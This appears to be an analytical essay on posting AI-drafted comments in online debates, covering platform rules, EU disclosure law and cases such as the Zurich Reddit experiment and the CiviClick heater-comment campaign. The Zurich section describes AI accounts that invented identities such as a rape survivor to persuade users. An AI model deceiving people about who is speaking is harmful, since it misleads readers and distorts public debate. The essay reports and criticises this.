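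*Don't Let LLMs Write for You* is stricter about mixed cases. It encourages people to have Claude look for sources and check facts, but argues that once their thinking is clear, they can and should write the text themselves. This is good advice for fluent writers, but some people who think clearly still struggle to write clearly in English.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, writes a text himself if it expresses opinions or uses "I". He lets a model proofread his posts, update documentation or even write a README, the file that introduces a software project. But he removes sentences like "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model made up that reason. That sentence has no "I" in it and looks like a plain fact about the code, but it is a claim about what Willison intended.

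Oxide makes a similar distinction between kinds of writing. Its staff must never use AI to write chat messages, emails or review comments, where readers expect to hear from a person. They may generate technical documentation if they verify it, because its readers care about correctness and hardly about the author. A reply to a neighbour is much closer to the first group. Under Willison's rule, an assistant could correct the resident's grammar but couldn't write the replies in requests 2 and 3, which are largely opinion. He chose the rule for himself, though, and it would be much harder to follow for a resident who struggles to write.

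This view is hardest to defend when the user endorses every word the assistant wrote. *Authorship without writing* points out that senior authors in many fields guide a project and vouch for its integrity without writing any of the paper, and argues that using an LLM can be analogous under specific conditions. It is hard to see why a resident couldn't vouch for an AI-written paragraph about buses in the same way.

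In the piece that Daily Nous quotes, Eric Schwitzgebel replies that nodding along to a text is very different from composing it. People accept a roughly suitable word once it is on the page, and he doubts that even experts know everything that shapes their own choice of words. The resident may therefore sincerely approve "will delay" when they would have written "might delay". *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), which is about research papers, holds that approving a text isn't enough unless the contributor can understand, justify and defend each claim in it. This is close to the standard for adopting a draft. Some users will meet it, but Schwitzgebel's point implies that probably fewer do than think they do.

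Once a user meets that standard, most of the testimony objection no longer applies, because the opponent can question them and hold them to what they posted. But the opponent can't tell whether the user has met it. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, uses the term "epistemic doppelgängers" for AI texts that readers can't distinguish from human ones. Similarly, a draft the user has thought through can look just like one they only skimmed. The opponent can ask a follow-up question to find out, but this only helps if the user answers without the assistant.

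## The view that the wrong lies in faking people, numbers or experience

Many people who wouldn't mind an AI-drafted comment about a bus lane would be angry to learn that a commenter had falsely claimed to be a nurse. In their view, a comment wrongs its readers if it gives them a false belief about who is speaking, who is paying, how many people agree or what the speaker has lived through. They think it matters less whether an assistant chose the words.

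Readers rely on those four facts and usually can't check them by reading more carefully. A councillor may raise the delayed ambulances at the next meeting because a nurse reported them. A neighbour who counts thirteen supporters may decide the argument is lost and stop replying. Learning that an assistant phrased a resident's post gives the councillor and the neighbour little reason to act differently if the resident believes the post and can defend it.

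People who want each other's own words can object that an AI-written reply also creates a false belief, that the poster wrote it. They are right, so defenders of this view need a reason to treat that belief as less serious than false beliefs about people, numbers or experience. The best reason is that readers care about authorship mainly because it tells them whether anyone in the thread actually holds the opinion expressed. When nobody does, as with a draft the user never read, readers are wrong about who is speaking, and the comment is deceptive on this view too. When the poster does hold the opinion, the remaining objection is that readers want the poster's own phrasing, which matters more in a thread where people have said so.

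One way to apply the view is to ask whether a comment would still deceive people if a person had typed every word.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, awards the successful comment a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025, through multiple semi-automated accounts and without telling anyone.

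According to the team's write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing anything after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, ran a knockout tournament with a language model as judge, and posted the winner at least ten minutes later.

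In an experiment that posted AI-generated comments on Reddit, a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. Even so, according to the moderators, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. So having a human check each comment doesn't prevent this sort of deception if the reviewer allows invented life stories.

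The team commented on 1,061 posts and dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%. People's own top-level comments earned one 3% of the time.

These numbers are weak evidence that AI argues better than people. More than half the posts dropped out, but that alone can't explain the gap. If the three groups were about the same size, the replies earned roughly 70 deltas, and 70 out of 1,061 would still be more than twice the human rate. The comparison with people is a bigger problem. The human figure includes everyone who left a top-level comment, even a hasty one-line comment, while each AI reply had been selected from 16 candidates. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual regulars, and the personalised replies did better than about 99% of them.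 But a delta records only that a poster said, in public and soon afterwards, that a comment had shifted their view, and nobody checked a month later whether the change had lasted.

The invented identities make the result even harder to interpret. A reply from a supposed rape survivor persuades partly because readers believe the story. The write-up doesn't compare replies that had such stories with replies that didn't, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the arguments. Controlled experiments, in which people know they are being studied, are a better guide to how much the arguments themselves persuade.

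The moderators told the community about the study in late April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to the moderators, the faculty's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university first responded that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The accounts the moderators listed ended up suspended.

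Most of the wrong would remain if research assistants had written every comment themselves. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had said things like "I am a sexual assault survivor" when this was "manifestly untrue", and it would have been just as untrue if a person had written it. The moderators also didn't object to all research on AI persuasion. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone.

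If humans had typed the comments, the experiment would not have broken the AI rule, but it would still have lacked consent. The false-belief view doesn't account for this serious wrong, because researchers can experiment on people without their agreement while telling them nothing false. Nor does it account for the wrong of guessing a stranger's ethnicity and politics from their old comments.

The hardest replies to judge are those that made a fair argument and claimed no particular identity. One commenter on the article asked why it matters that an AI wrote a comment, since the words had their effect and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. Another wrote that they change their mind online only if they sense that they are talking to a person, and wondered whether an AI's "single Black parent" would reflect real ones or a remix of stereotypes. The second commenter is surely right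 about life stories. It is less clear that the writer's identity matters in an argument about teachers' pay, the subject of the sample thread in the team's write-up. A poster can weigh the reasons without trusting whoever offers them, though they would still wrongly think that a person disagreed with them.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick,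 which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff contacted 172 people named on the emails to check whether they had sent them. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent letters, and three knew nothing about them. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air board, later wrote that "a majority of respondents" had disowned the comments, which is accurate but refers to only three people. Even if the five were a random sample, the real share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't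 random, since someone who discovers a letter they never sent has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending one.

Staff also noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted, and that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. An advocacy platform might forward letters that way with everyone's permission, so the shared address is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove forgery.

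CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. He and Klink had described the work earlier in a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected Victory*. Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters", and Clevinger said his staff had approached more than half a million people to get them. The district changed its proposals halfway through, so the campaign ran a second round. Klink said it brought in three times as many letters as the first. Some people may well have written twice, in which case the 20,000 emails came from fewer than 20,000 people, even if every email was genuine.

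It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote. Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have a reason to say that in a paid article. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, directors who sat on the air board credited more than 250 people who spoke out against the plan. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that about 250 people joined the meeting, including some who supported the plan.

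No one has settled what happened. Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate in March 2026, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. The Sierra Club supported the rules and treats AI authorship as established. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported in about mid-March. By June, the district still hadn't concluded that AI had written the comments and was considering a system to verify that a human had sent each one, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Groups that supported the rules have put the comments in a searchable database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, which could eventually produce better evidence than five replies.

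The most important question is whether the named residents agreed to the emails, and the argument over AI has somewhat distracted from it. CiviClick's staff would have deceived the board just as much if they had typed 20,000 emails by hand and signed them with residents' names without asking. AI drafting would be a minor matter by comparison if the residents had read and approved every email. Nichols's column, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, called the use of residents' identities without consent the most concerning part. The column needed a correction because it said that a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area had used AI, which the group behind that campaign denies, but the correction did not concern her complaint about the names.

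The Bay Area campaign also shows how readers can be wrong about who is paying. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that regulators considering a rule on gas water heaters received dozens of emails that seemed to come from worried locals. A software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group, had sent at least 85 of them. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the quarter in which it campaigned against the rule. The council didn't say what the money was for, so Chevron's money may not have paid for the emails. Even so, the regulators had reason to want to know the council's role, whoever wrote the emails.

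A case in New Mexico suggests that a campaign can mislead officials about numbers without any AI writing. Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments on an air permit for a data centre. About 60% contained the same form letter in favour of the project, and residents had complained that their names were on letters they never agreed to. About 4,700 comments, mostly against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses. Torrez said his analysis didn't show who was responsible for any comment or what they intended, but that officials couldn't treat the comments as a measure of public opinion until somebody had verified them.

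### The false beliefs behind the eight requests

The same questions apply to the resident who supports the bus lane.

| Request | What people may wrongly believe | Who is misled | If the resident typed it unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct my grammar | The resident writes flawless English | Anyone who notices | No false belief |
| 2. Turn my notes into a reply | The resident chose the sentences | Mainly the opponent | No false belief |
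| 3. Write the strongest answer | The resident holds this view and understands it | The opponent | Same, if they don't believe it |
| 4. Say I am a nurse | A nurse saw ambulances delayed | Everyone who reads it or hears about it | Same |
| 5. Leave out the bus company's money | The resident has no paid interest | Onlookers and the council | Same |
| 6. Write twelve replies for different accounts | Twelve more people support the lane | People judging the balance of opinion | Same |
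| 7. Keep answering overnight | The resident is reading and replying | The opponent | Same only if a friend does the answering |
| 8. Deny that I use AI | The resident writes without AI | The accuser and onlookers | Same, if the denial is false |

The nurse story and the twelve voices are the most serious cases. A resident can make the view in an assistant's draft their own by reading it carefully, but the claims to be a nurse or twelve different people would still be false. The harm can also spread beyond the thread, because a council officer may repeat the ambulance story to people who never saw the comment. The extra accounts are most effective on people who skim the replies to see which side is bigger. They also mislead the lane's genuine supporters into thinking more people agree with them than actually do.

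Failing to disclose payment from the bus company is harder to judge, because every sentence in the comment can be true. Nobody expects people in local arguments to list all their interests, such as the possibility that a faster bus might raise the value of their house. Payment is different because it gives someone a reason to post whether or not they believe what they say. A paid resident who would have supported the lane unpaid misleads people less, but readers can't tell whether this is true, and the resident isn't an impartial judge of it.

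A false denial can harm the opponent, because onlookers who believe the resident will conclude that the accusation was baseless and may take the opponent less seriously from then on. If the denial is true, however, it corrects a mistake.

Posting the strongest answer doesn't deceive the opponent if the resident has adopted it, and posting the overnight replies wouldn't either if the resident told the opponent that a program is answering until morning. At most, the first two requests give people too high an opinion of the resident's writing. That hardly matters in a dispute about buses, though it might in one about who should edit the town newsletter.

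### Fifty replies, varied letters and embroidered stories

Suppose the resident is sincere and unpaid, uses one account under their own name, and posts fifty AI-drafted replies a day. Nobody is wrong about who is speaking or how many people agree, since the same name is on every reply. Yet the other residents may reasonably feel that one person has taken over the thread.

The time involved makes this case less innocent than it looks. At the earlier estimate of 5.68 minutes per reply for someone who reads, thinks and checks, fifty replies take nearly five hours. Posting the drafts almost unchanged takes about one hour. A resident with a full-time job who posts fifty replies every day is probably not thinking most of them through, so their opponents are wrong about how much thought went into them. A retired resident might really spend the five hours. In that case there is no significant deception,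 and the objection is that one person is taking up too much of everyone's attention. The same objection would apply to someone who typed all fifty by hand in a little over six hours. A limit on the number of replies, rather than a label, would solve that problem.

Campaigns have long given supporters a form letter to sign. With an assistant, a campaign can give each of a thousand real supporters a differently worded letter, which each of them reads, agrees with and sends under their own name. Clevinger boasted of something similar in the sponsored article, contrasting CiviClick's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with other platforms' standard letters.

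The official who opens those letters may still wrongly assume that each sender worked out what to say, because every letter is different. A thousand identical letters would obviously come from a campaign, and the official could treat them like a petition. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator who has introduced a bill on AI-generated comments, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on people having to make some effort to express an opinion, and that AI could reduce that effort to zero. In New Mexico, the repeated wording helped the attorney general recognise the form letters. If the wording had varied, he would have had to rely much more on internet addresses and phone numbers.

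If the campaign asks each supporter about their own boiler, budget and reasons, and an assistant writes up the answers, the differences between the letters are real. This is the same kind of help as turning a resident's notes into a reply. If software only rewords the same three talking points, the differences are fake, and their main effect is to hide the campaign. Futurism reports that CiviClick advertises "auto-randomizing" messaging, which sounds closer to rewording, but that doesn't show that it used the feature in California. A team of copywriters could create the same false impression at greater expense. The letter could correct that impression by saying that the campaign supplied the draft, but not by saying only that AI wrote it.

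In the third case, the resident saw an ambulance stuck behind cars on the main road last winter and tells the assistant about it. The assistant writes that on a wet Tuesday in November an ambulance sat outside the bakery for six minutes with its siren going. The resident remembers the ambulance, but not the day, the bakery or how long it was stuck. They leave the details in because they think the story is basically true and reads better with them.

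Some of those details matter more than others. Few people would change their minds about the lane on learning that it hadn't been raining. But six minutes is a measurement, and another supporter may quote it to the council. If the ambulance service then checks its records for November and finds no such delay, people may stop believing that the resident saw an ambulance at all. Even the rain does some harm, because small details make the resident's memory seem far clearer than it is.

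People added invented details to their stories long before they had assistants, and readers end up with the same false belief either way. But someone who makes up "six minutes" usually knows it, while someone skimming a draft may mistake the figure for their own memory, especially months after the event. To keep the story honest, the resident has to check every detail against what they remember and cut any they aren't sure of, such as the bakery.

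## What discussion platforms allow and require

Whether the resident may post an AI draft depends heavily on the platform. Hacker News bans even comments whose grammar an AI has corrected. Reddit lets a person post comments written entirely by AI, unless the subreddit (a community within Reddit) has its own rule. X has detailed rules for software that posts replies, but they don't cover a person who pastes in a draft. The smaller forums mostly regulate the use of AI in writing comments, while the large networks are more concerned with whether a person is running the account.

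### Hacker News and AI-edited comments

Since March 2026, the Hacker News guidelines have included the line "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments", on the grounds that the site is for conversation between humans. The ban on generated comments was already an unwritten rule. In 2025, a moderator who posts as dang wrote that the site had never allowed them, even long before ChatGPT. He was reluctant to add the rule to the guidelines because it arguably followed from the existing ones, the area was fuzzy and changing fast, and the community was handling the problem well.

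Users can easily miss an unwritten rule, though. In December 2025, a Hacker News user started an *Ask HN* thread about whether the site's guidelines should forbid replies of the form "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said". Those replies disclose where the text came from, but the user objected to them because long generated passages get in the way of reading what people wrote.

The ban on AI-edited comments is the stricter half of the rule, and it covers request 1. According to dang, the moderators included it to protect people who use ChatGPT to fix their English and don't realise how badly other users will receive the result. He had seen many of them get flamed. In an earlier comment, dang said the site would be better off with what non-native speakers originally wrote, but a nervous newcomer couldn't know this. He also thought a lack of new users threatened the site more than falling quality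 did.

This is a kind reason for a strict rule, but the rule protects only people who read the guidelines before they post, and it makes sense only for edits that other people notice. One user replied that they mostly use a language model to catch typos, which nobody sees because the fixes leave no trace. If an assistant changes "there" to "their", no one will flame the resident for it, so the ban doesn't protect them from anything. Another user wondered whether asking an AI for synonyms would count. The moderators deliberately keep the guidelines imprecise and don't intend to settle such questions in advance, and dang says this guideline needs caution and care. A resident who has an assistant fix two commas breaks the rule as written, but moderators probably wouldn't act on it.

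### LessWrong's line between light and heavy editing

LessWrong used to tell people who wrote with AI help to spend at least a minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. A 90-word reply would have needed at least 1.8 minutes, which is longer than the 1.18 minutes freelancers averaged on their AI-drafted letters. In practice, the style rule amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

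The policy that replaced it in March 2026 draws on TsviBT's essay about testimony. Text that a model wrote must go in a labelled block whose header names the model, even if a person then edited it. So must text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. A person's text needs no label if a model only lightly edited it, or if the person used a model to find facts, examples or arguments but didn't borrow its language. The rule helps readers tell who wrote the sentences, but it does much less to show where the ideas came from. For example, a resident who got the point about junction capacity from an assistant could post it unlabelled in their own words.

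The policy's entire footnote on what "substantially" means is "We'll know it when we see it." In the discussion below the announcement, a moderator explained that changing a few scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy editing. By that standard, request 1 needs no label and request 2 does.

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose that imitates samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He thought the policy required him to label several of his popular posts as AI output, but the moderators told him the posts were fine. None of them had triggered the site's detector, and one moderator said the result was acceptable if Nanda wouldn't have to disown a sentence if asked why he believed it. That condition is very close to requiring him to adopt the draft as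 his own.

But the moderators don't let everyone apply that test to themselves. When Nanda suggested that authors could declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it, a moderator replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call". He said that many well-regarded users had got it wrong too, though less often than newcomers. Authors who have used AI heavily but stand behind every claim can ask the moderators for permission to skip the label. This can work for an essay, but a live argument would move on before the moderators answered. For people who aren't fluent in English, the site suggests writing in their own language and having a model translate it word for word.

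Readers also have to notice the labels. LessWrong marks blocks of AI-generated text partly with a different typeface, and one user at first thought that only the paragraph with the model's name was AI-generated.

### The EA Forum's move to automatic labels

The EA Forum first relied on authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some users added disclosures even when they had used AI only for research or hadn't used it at all. One commenter thought the default warning box had scared people into mentioning every kind of AI use, and was tired of skipping sentences about copy-editing at the top of new posts. Meanwhile, people who posted low-effort AI writing were claiming to have edited it carefully. This is the moderators' impression and not a count, but the disclosures became hard to use because careful and careless authors could open with much the same sentence.

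On 3 July 2026, the forum stopped requiring these statements and began labelling posts automatically. It runs each post through Pangram's detector and either leaves it unlabelled or marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators had already been using the detector privately to decide who needed to disclose, and found it remarkably accurate, although short replies are harder to classify than long posts. They chose broad bands so that the labels wouldn't depend on precise scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled.

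Authors who disagree with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. They can show an earlier draft as evidence if they kept one, but an author who typed straight into the editor may have only their word. Authors can also check for a label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This warns honest writers, but it also lets someone reword an AI draft until the label disappears. The forum gets roughly what it wanted if they rewrite the sentences themselves. If they use another program to disguise the text, readers may be worse off than they were without labels, because a missing label now looks like evidence that a person wrote the post.

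The labels estimate who chose the words, but they can't show whether the author has read, checked and endorsed them, which the old statements were at least meant to do. A second-language writer who spent an evening going over every paragraph with an assistant can get the same label as someone who pasted in the first draft. One forum user thought it was a mistake to focus on wording, since a person can trust an AI's bad research, write it up in their own words and get no label. Another replied that readers can judge research for themselves and vote it down, but can't tell whose words they are reading. However good the argument was, that user wanted to know whether the other person was writing through an AI.

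The forum hasn't banned AI text because it wants users to choose what they read. But it does treat some AI replies as misconduct. For example, it would ban a user for spam if they fed popular posts into a model and asked for thoughtful replies in order to build a reputation. A resident who asks for one strong answer to one opponent is doing something much milder, though doing it in every thread would start to look similar.

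### Reddit's labels for automated accounts

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules for bots in March 2026 and deliberately left AI-written text out of them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that he called such text annoying but "part of how people will communicate in the future", and said the company's focus was on making sure a live human was behind each account. According to PPC Land (2026), communities can still set their own standards, so a person may post AI-written comments without saying so in a subreddit that has no rule about them.

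*AI Rules?* (2024), the most recent broad survey, found that rules about AI were still relatively uncommon among subreddits, although the number of subreddits with one had almost doubled in a year. Large communities and those about art or celebrities were more likely to have them, and many of the rules were about images. The figures are old, and a town's subreddit could easily have added a rule since. The debating community r/changemyview already had a rule against AI comments when the Zurich researchers posted there.

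Reddit requires software to be identified everywhere on the site. In a clarification of its rule against interfering with normal use, it defines "apps" to include traditional programs, bots, AI agents and any other account that no human operates. Apps must register, and they carry an [App] label. Reddit allows a single labelled account that posts automatically but prohibits using scripts or AI to create dozens of accounts. Its *Responsible Builder Policy* also forbids apps from getting around the labels.

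For request 7, the opponent can see from this label that a program is answering. But the label covers the whole account, so if the resident's program posts from the resident's own account, comments the resident typed by hand will also look automated. Reddit therefore encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). PPC Land points out that a volunteer moderator who uses a script for routine chores could also get the label, despite writing every comment in an ordinary browser.

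### X's limits on automated replies

X restricts automated accounts much more tightly than Reddit does. A bot may reply only to people who engaged with it first, may post only one reply per interaction, and must stop when asked. Its profile must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator, and link to a human-managed account. A bot that posts AI-generated replies needs X's approval before launch, and even then it may not impersonate a human. A program that argued overnight in the resident's name without disclosing that it was automated would break several of these rules.

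The rules apply to automated accounts, so they don't stop a person from pasting in a reply that an assistant wrote. When X removed 42,000 accounts in July 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, explained that the objection was to people using AI to engage with others "without a human in the loop", according to Search Engine Journal. A resident who reads a draft and posts it is, at least formally, a human in the loop, though X hasn't said how closely that person must read it.

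### Platforms with their own writing tools

Some platforms would find it awkward to ban AI drafting because they offer it themselves. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Seventeen had their own AI tools, and Facebook's included a writing assistant for posts. On X, some of the spammers Bier was pursuing had used Grok, the company's own AI, to produce their replies.

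A platform with a built-in writing tool can record who uses it, so it could label those drafts without a detector. These labels would still miss text pasted in from ChatGPT or Claude, and they might push people towards those tools instead.

Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for AI-generated content. Most of these extended existing rules, such as those on impersonation, to AI material. Only five restricted AI content that was otherwise acceptable, and Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn were not among them. Those three were among the 18 platforms with provisions on disclosing or labelling AI content, but such provisions may not cover written comments. TikTok, for example, defined AI-generated content as images, video or audio. Pixiv, a Japanese art site, counted only works made entirely or mostly by AI. Under a definition like Pixiv's, an assistant could reword the resident's whole comment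 and the result might still not count as AI-generated. The survey is more than a year old, and platforms often change their policy pages.

### The rules applied to four requests

The table shows what would happen if the resident posted in each place. The Reddit row assumes a subreddit without its own AI rule.

| Platform | 1. Correct my grammar | 2. Turn my notes into a reply | 3. Write the strongest answer | 7. Keep answering overnight |
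|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | Banned, though moderators use judgement | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| LessWrong | Allowed if the edits are light | Needs a labelled AI block | Needs a labelled AI block | Every reply would need a block, at the least |
| EA Forum | Allowed | Allowed; posts get an automatic label | Allowed once; habitual use may count as spam | Likely to count as spam |
| Reddit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Only from a registered account with an [App] label |
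| X | Outside the automation rules | Outside the automation rules | Outside the automation rules | Only with approval, a bot label and an opponent who engaged first |

The platforms disagree most about request 2, which is the easiest of the drafting requests to defend. None clearly distinguishes it from request 3, although the resident supplies the arguments in request 2 and the assistant supplies them in request 3. A moderator sees the finished comment but not the resident's notes, and so can't tell who supplied the arguments.

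The same difficulty limits every rule about AI-written text. On Hacker News, readers flag comments and moderators judge them. They can catch a reply that sounds like ChatGPT, but will miss one that has been lightly edited. dang expects the community to get better at recognising AI text as it sees more of it, and describes the result as a race. The guidelines also ask people to email the moderators about suspected astroturfing or shilling rather than make accusations in the thread, because such suspicions are usually mistaken. One user wished for a similar rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop".

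LessWrong and the EA Forum supplement their own judgement with software that detects AI-written text. LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, and in March it lowered the threshold and extended the check to established users. The EA Forum labels posts but leaves them up, so a mistaken label harms the author less than a mistaken rejection would. Both sites announced these checks for posts, and a two-line reply in an argument gives a detector far less text to analyse.

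Subreddit moderators are mostly volunteers, and a rule can fail for months without anyone noticing, as r/changemyview's did during the Zurich experiment. Since August 2026, moderators of new subreddits have had a tool called Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a comment breaks the intent of a rule. They can have it flag comments for review or remove them outright, and can first test a rule on old posts (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Reddit had tested the tool in more than 700 communities but didn't consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. It should help with rules against insults or off-topic remarks, because the text of a comment shows whether it breaks them. A rule against AI writing is harder to enforce this way, because the model would have to guess how the comment was written.

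Companies have better evidence about automation, since software leaves traces in how fast, how often and by what route it posts. Reddit says it removes around 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees them. If an account merely looks suspicious, Reddit may ask for proof that a person is behind it. For now, it uses Face ID or a passkey, a login that requires a physical action such as touching a key. A passkey doesn't show whether the same person runs other accounts, or whether they will still be there an hour later. Someone could pass the check and then leave a program to post for them.

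Reddit also plans to treat users' complaints as a signal, including comments in the thread that call someone a bot. PPC Land notes the risk that people will use this against those whose views they dislike.

X's July sweep was aimed mainly at accounts run for money. Bier said most of the accounts were posting bland commentary about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotions. One persistent spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. X now takes 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method. That is quick for a company, but a program that answered one opponent from midnight until seven would probably have finished before anyone at X looked at it. The sweep also caught at least one person by mistake, who got his account back about 12 hours after asking for a review.

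## What the law requires to be disclosed

Few laws require someone who isn't paid to post to tell readers that an AI assistant wrote their comment. The European Union has the broadest rule, which applies mainly to organisations and people who post for a living. The United States has no general federal rule on labelling AI-written text, though some American laws cover automated accounts, fake comments to public agencies and hidden payments.

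### The EU's rule on AI-written text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires a "deployer" of an AI system to disclose when AI generated or manipulated a text that the deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets each of these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

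A comment about the bus lane meets most of the conditions. The Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, which is true of an open thread but not of a small, closed chat group. A residents' group with 3,000 members, each approved by a moderator, is harder to classify. A text informs the public if its purpose is to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so an argument qualifies, but a reply that only says "Agreed!" probably doesn't. Local matters can be of public interest, and one of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

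The resident still has no duty to label the comment, because they aren't a deployer. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, excluding personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples of personal use include students who have AI write their homework and individuals who make deepfakes and share them on social media. Those deepfakes count as personal use even though they are shared publicly, so a resident's public comment about buses can too. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, takes the same position.

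The Court of Justice could disagree with the Commission. The AI Act excludes "purely personal" activity, and EU data protection law has a similar exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused that exemption to a Swedish woman who had put details about colleagues in her parish on a public web page, because anyone could read them. If the court read the AI Act the same way, posting in an open thread might not be purely personal. The Commission's reading seems better, since the Act's definition of a deployer depends on whether the use is professional, but the question is unsettled until the court rules.

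### Campaigns, employees and paid posters

A campaign organisation that uses an assistant to write public comments is a deployer. So is a bus company that instructs an employee to draft comments this way, and the duty then belongs to the company, not the employee. An employee who argues for the lane at home, on their own initiative, is probably acting privately, though that would be harder to claim if the employer had encouraged them.

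An influencer who earns money from posting is also a deployer. The Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or if it is otherwise part of a business, trade or freelance work. If the bus company in request 5 pays the resident every month to post, the resident probably has to label AI-written comments. A single payment of €50 isn't a regular benefit, but a court might still regard the posting as freelance work.

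Responsibility depends partly on who decided to use AI. A company that commissions an advertising agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. By the same reasoning, the bus company may have no duty if it pays someone to argue for the lane and lets them choose the method. Responsibility is also unclear when a campaign writes drafts with AI and a thousand supporters post them. The Commission says people acting on behalf of a professional deployer come under that deployer's duties, but a supporter who agrees with the draft can reasonably claim to be speaking for themselves.

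Even a deployer doesn't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission counts it as review only if someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance and at least checks the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer signs off. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and the Commission expects the public to be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

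This is close to the standard for adopting a draft, but it requires more expertise. A campaign's transport specialist could check a draft about junction capacity and post it unlabelled, but a paid influencer who knows nothing about traffic probably couldn't, however carefully they read it. An influencer who uses a pseudonym would also have trouble providing the contact details.

The exception limits what readers can learn from the labels. If every deployer obeys the law, a label on a campaign's comment will mainly show that nobody reviewed it properly, and an unlabelled comment may still be entirely AI-written. The maximum fine for a company that breaks the rule is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

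### The assistant provider's duties

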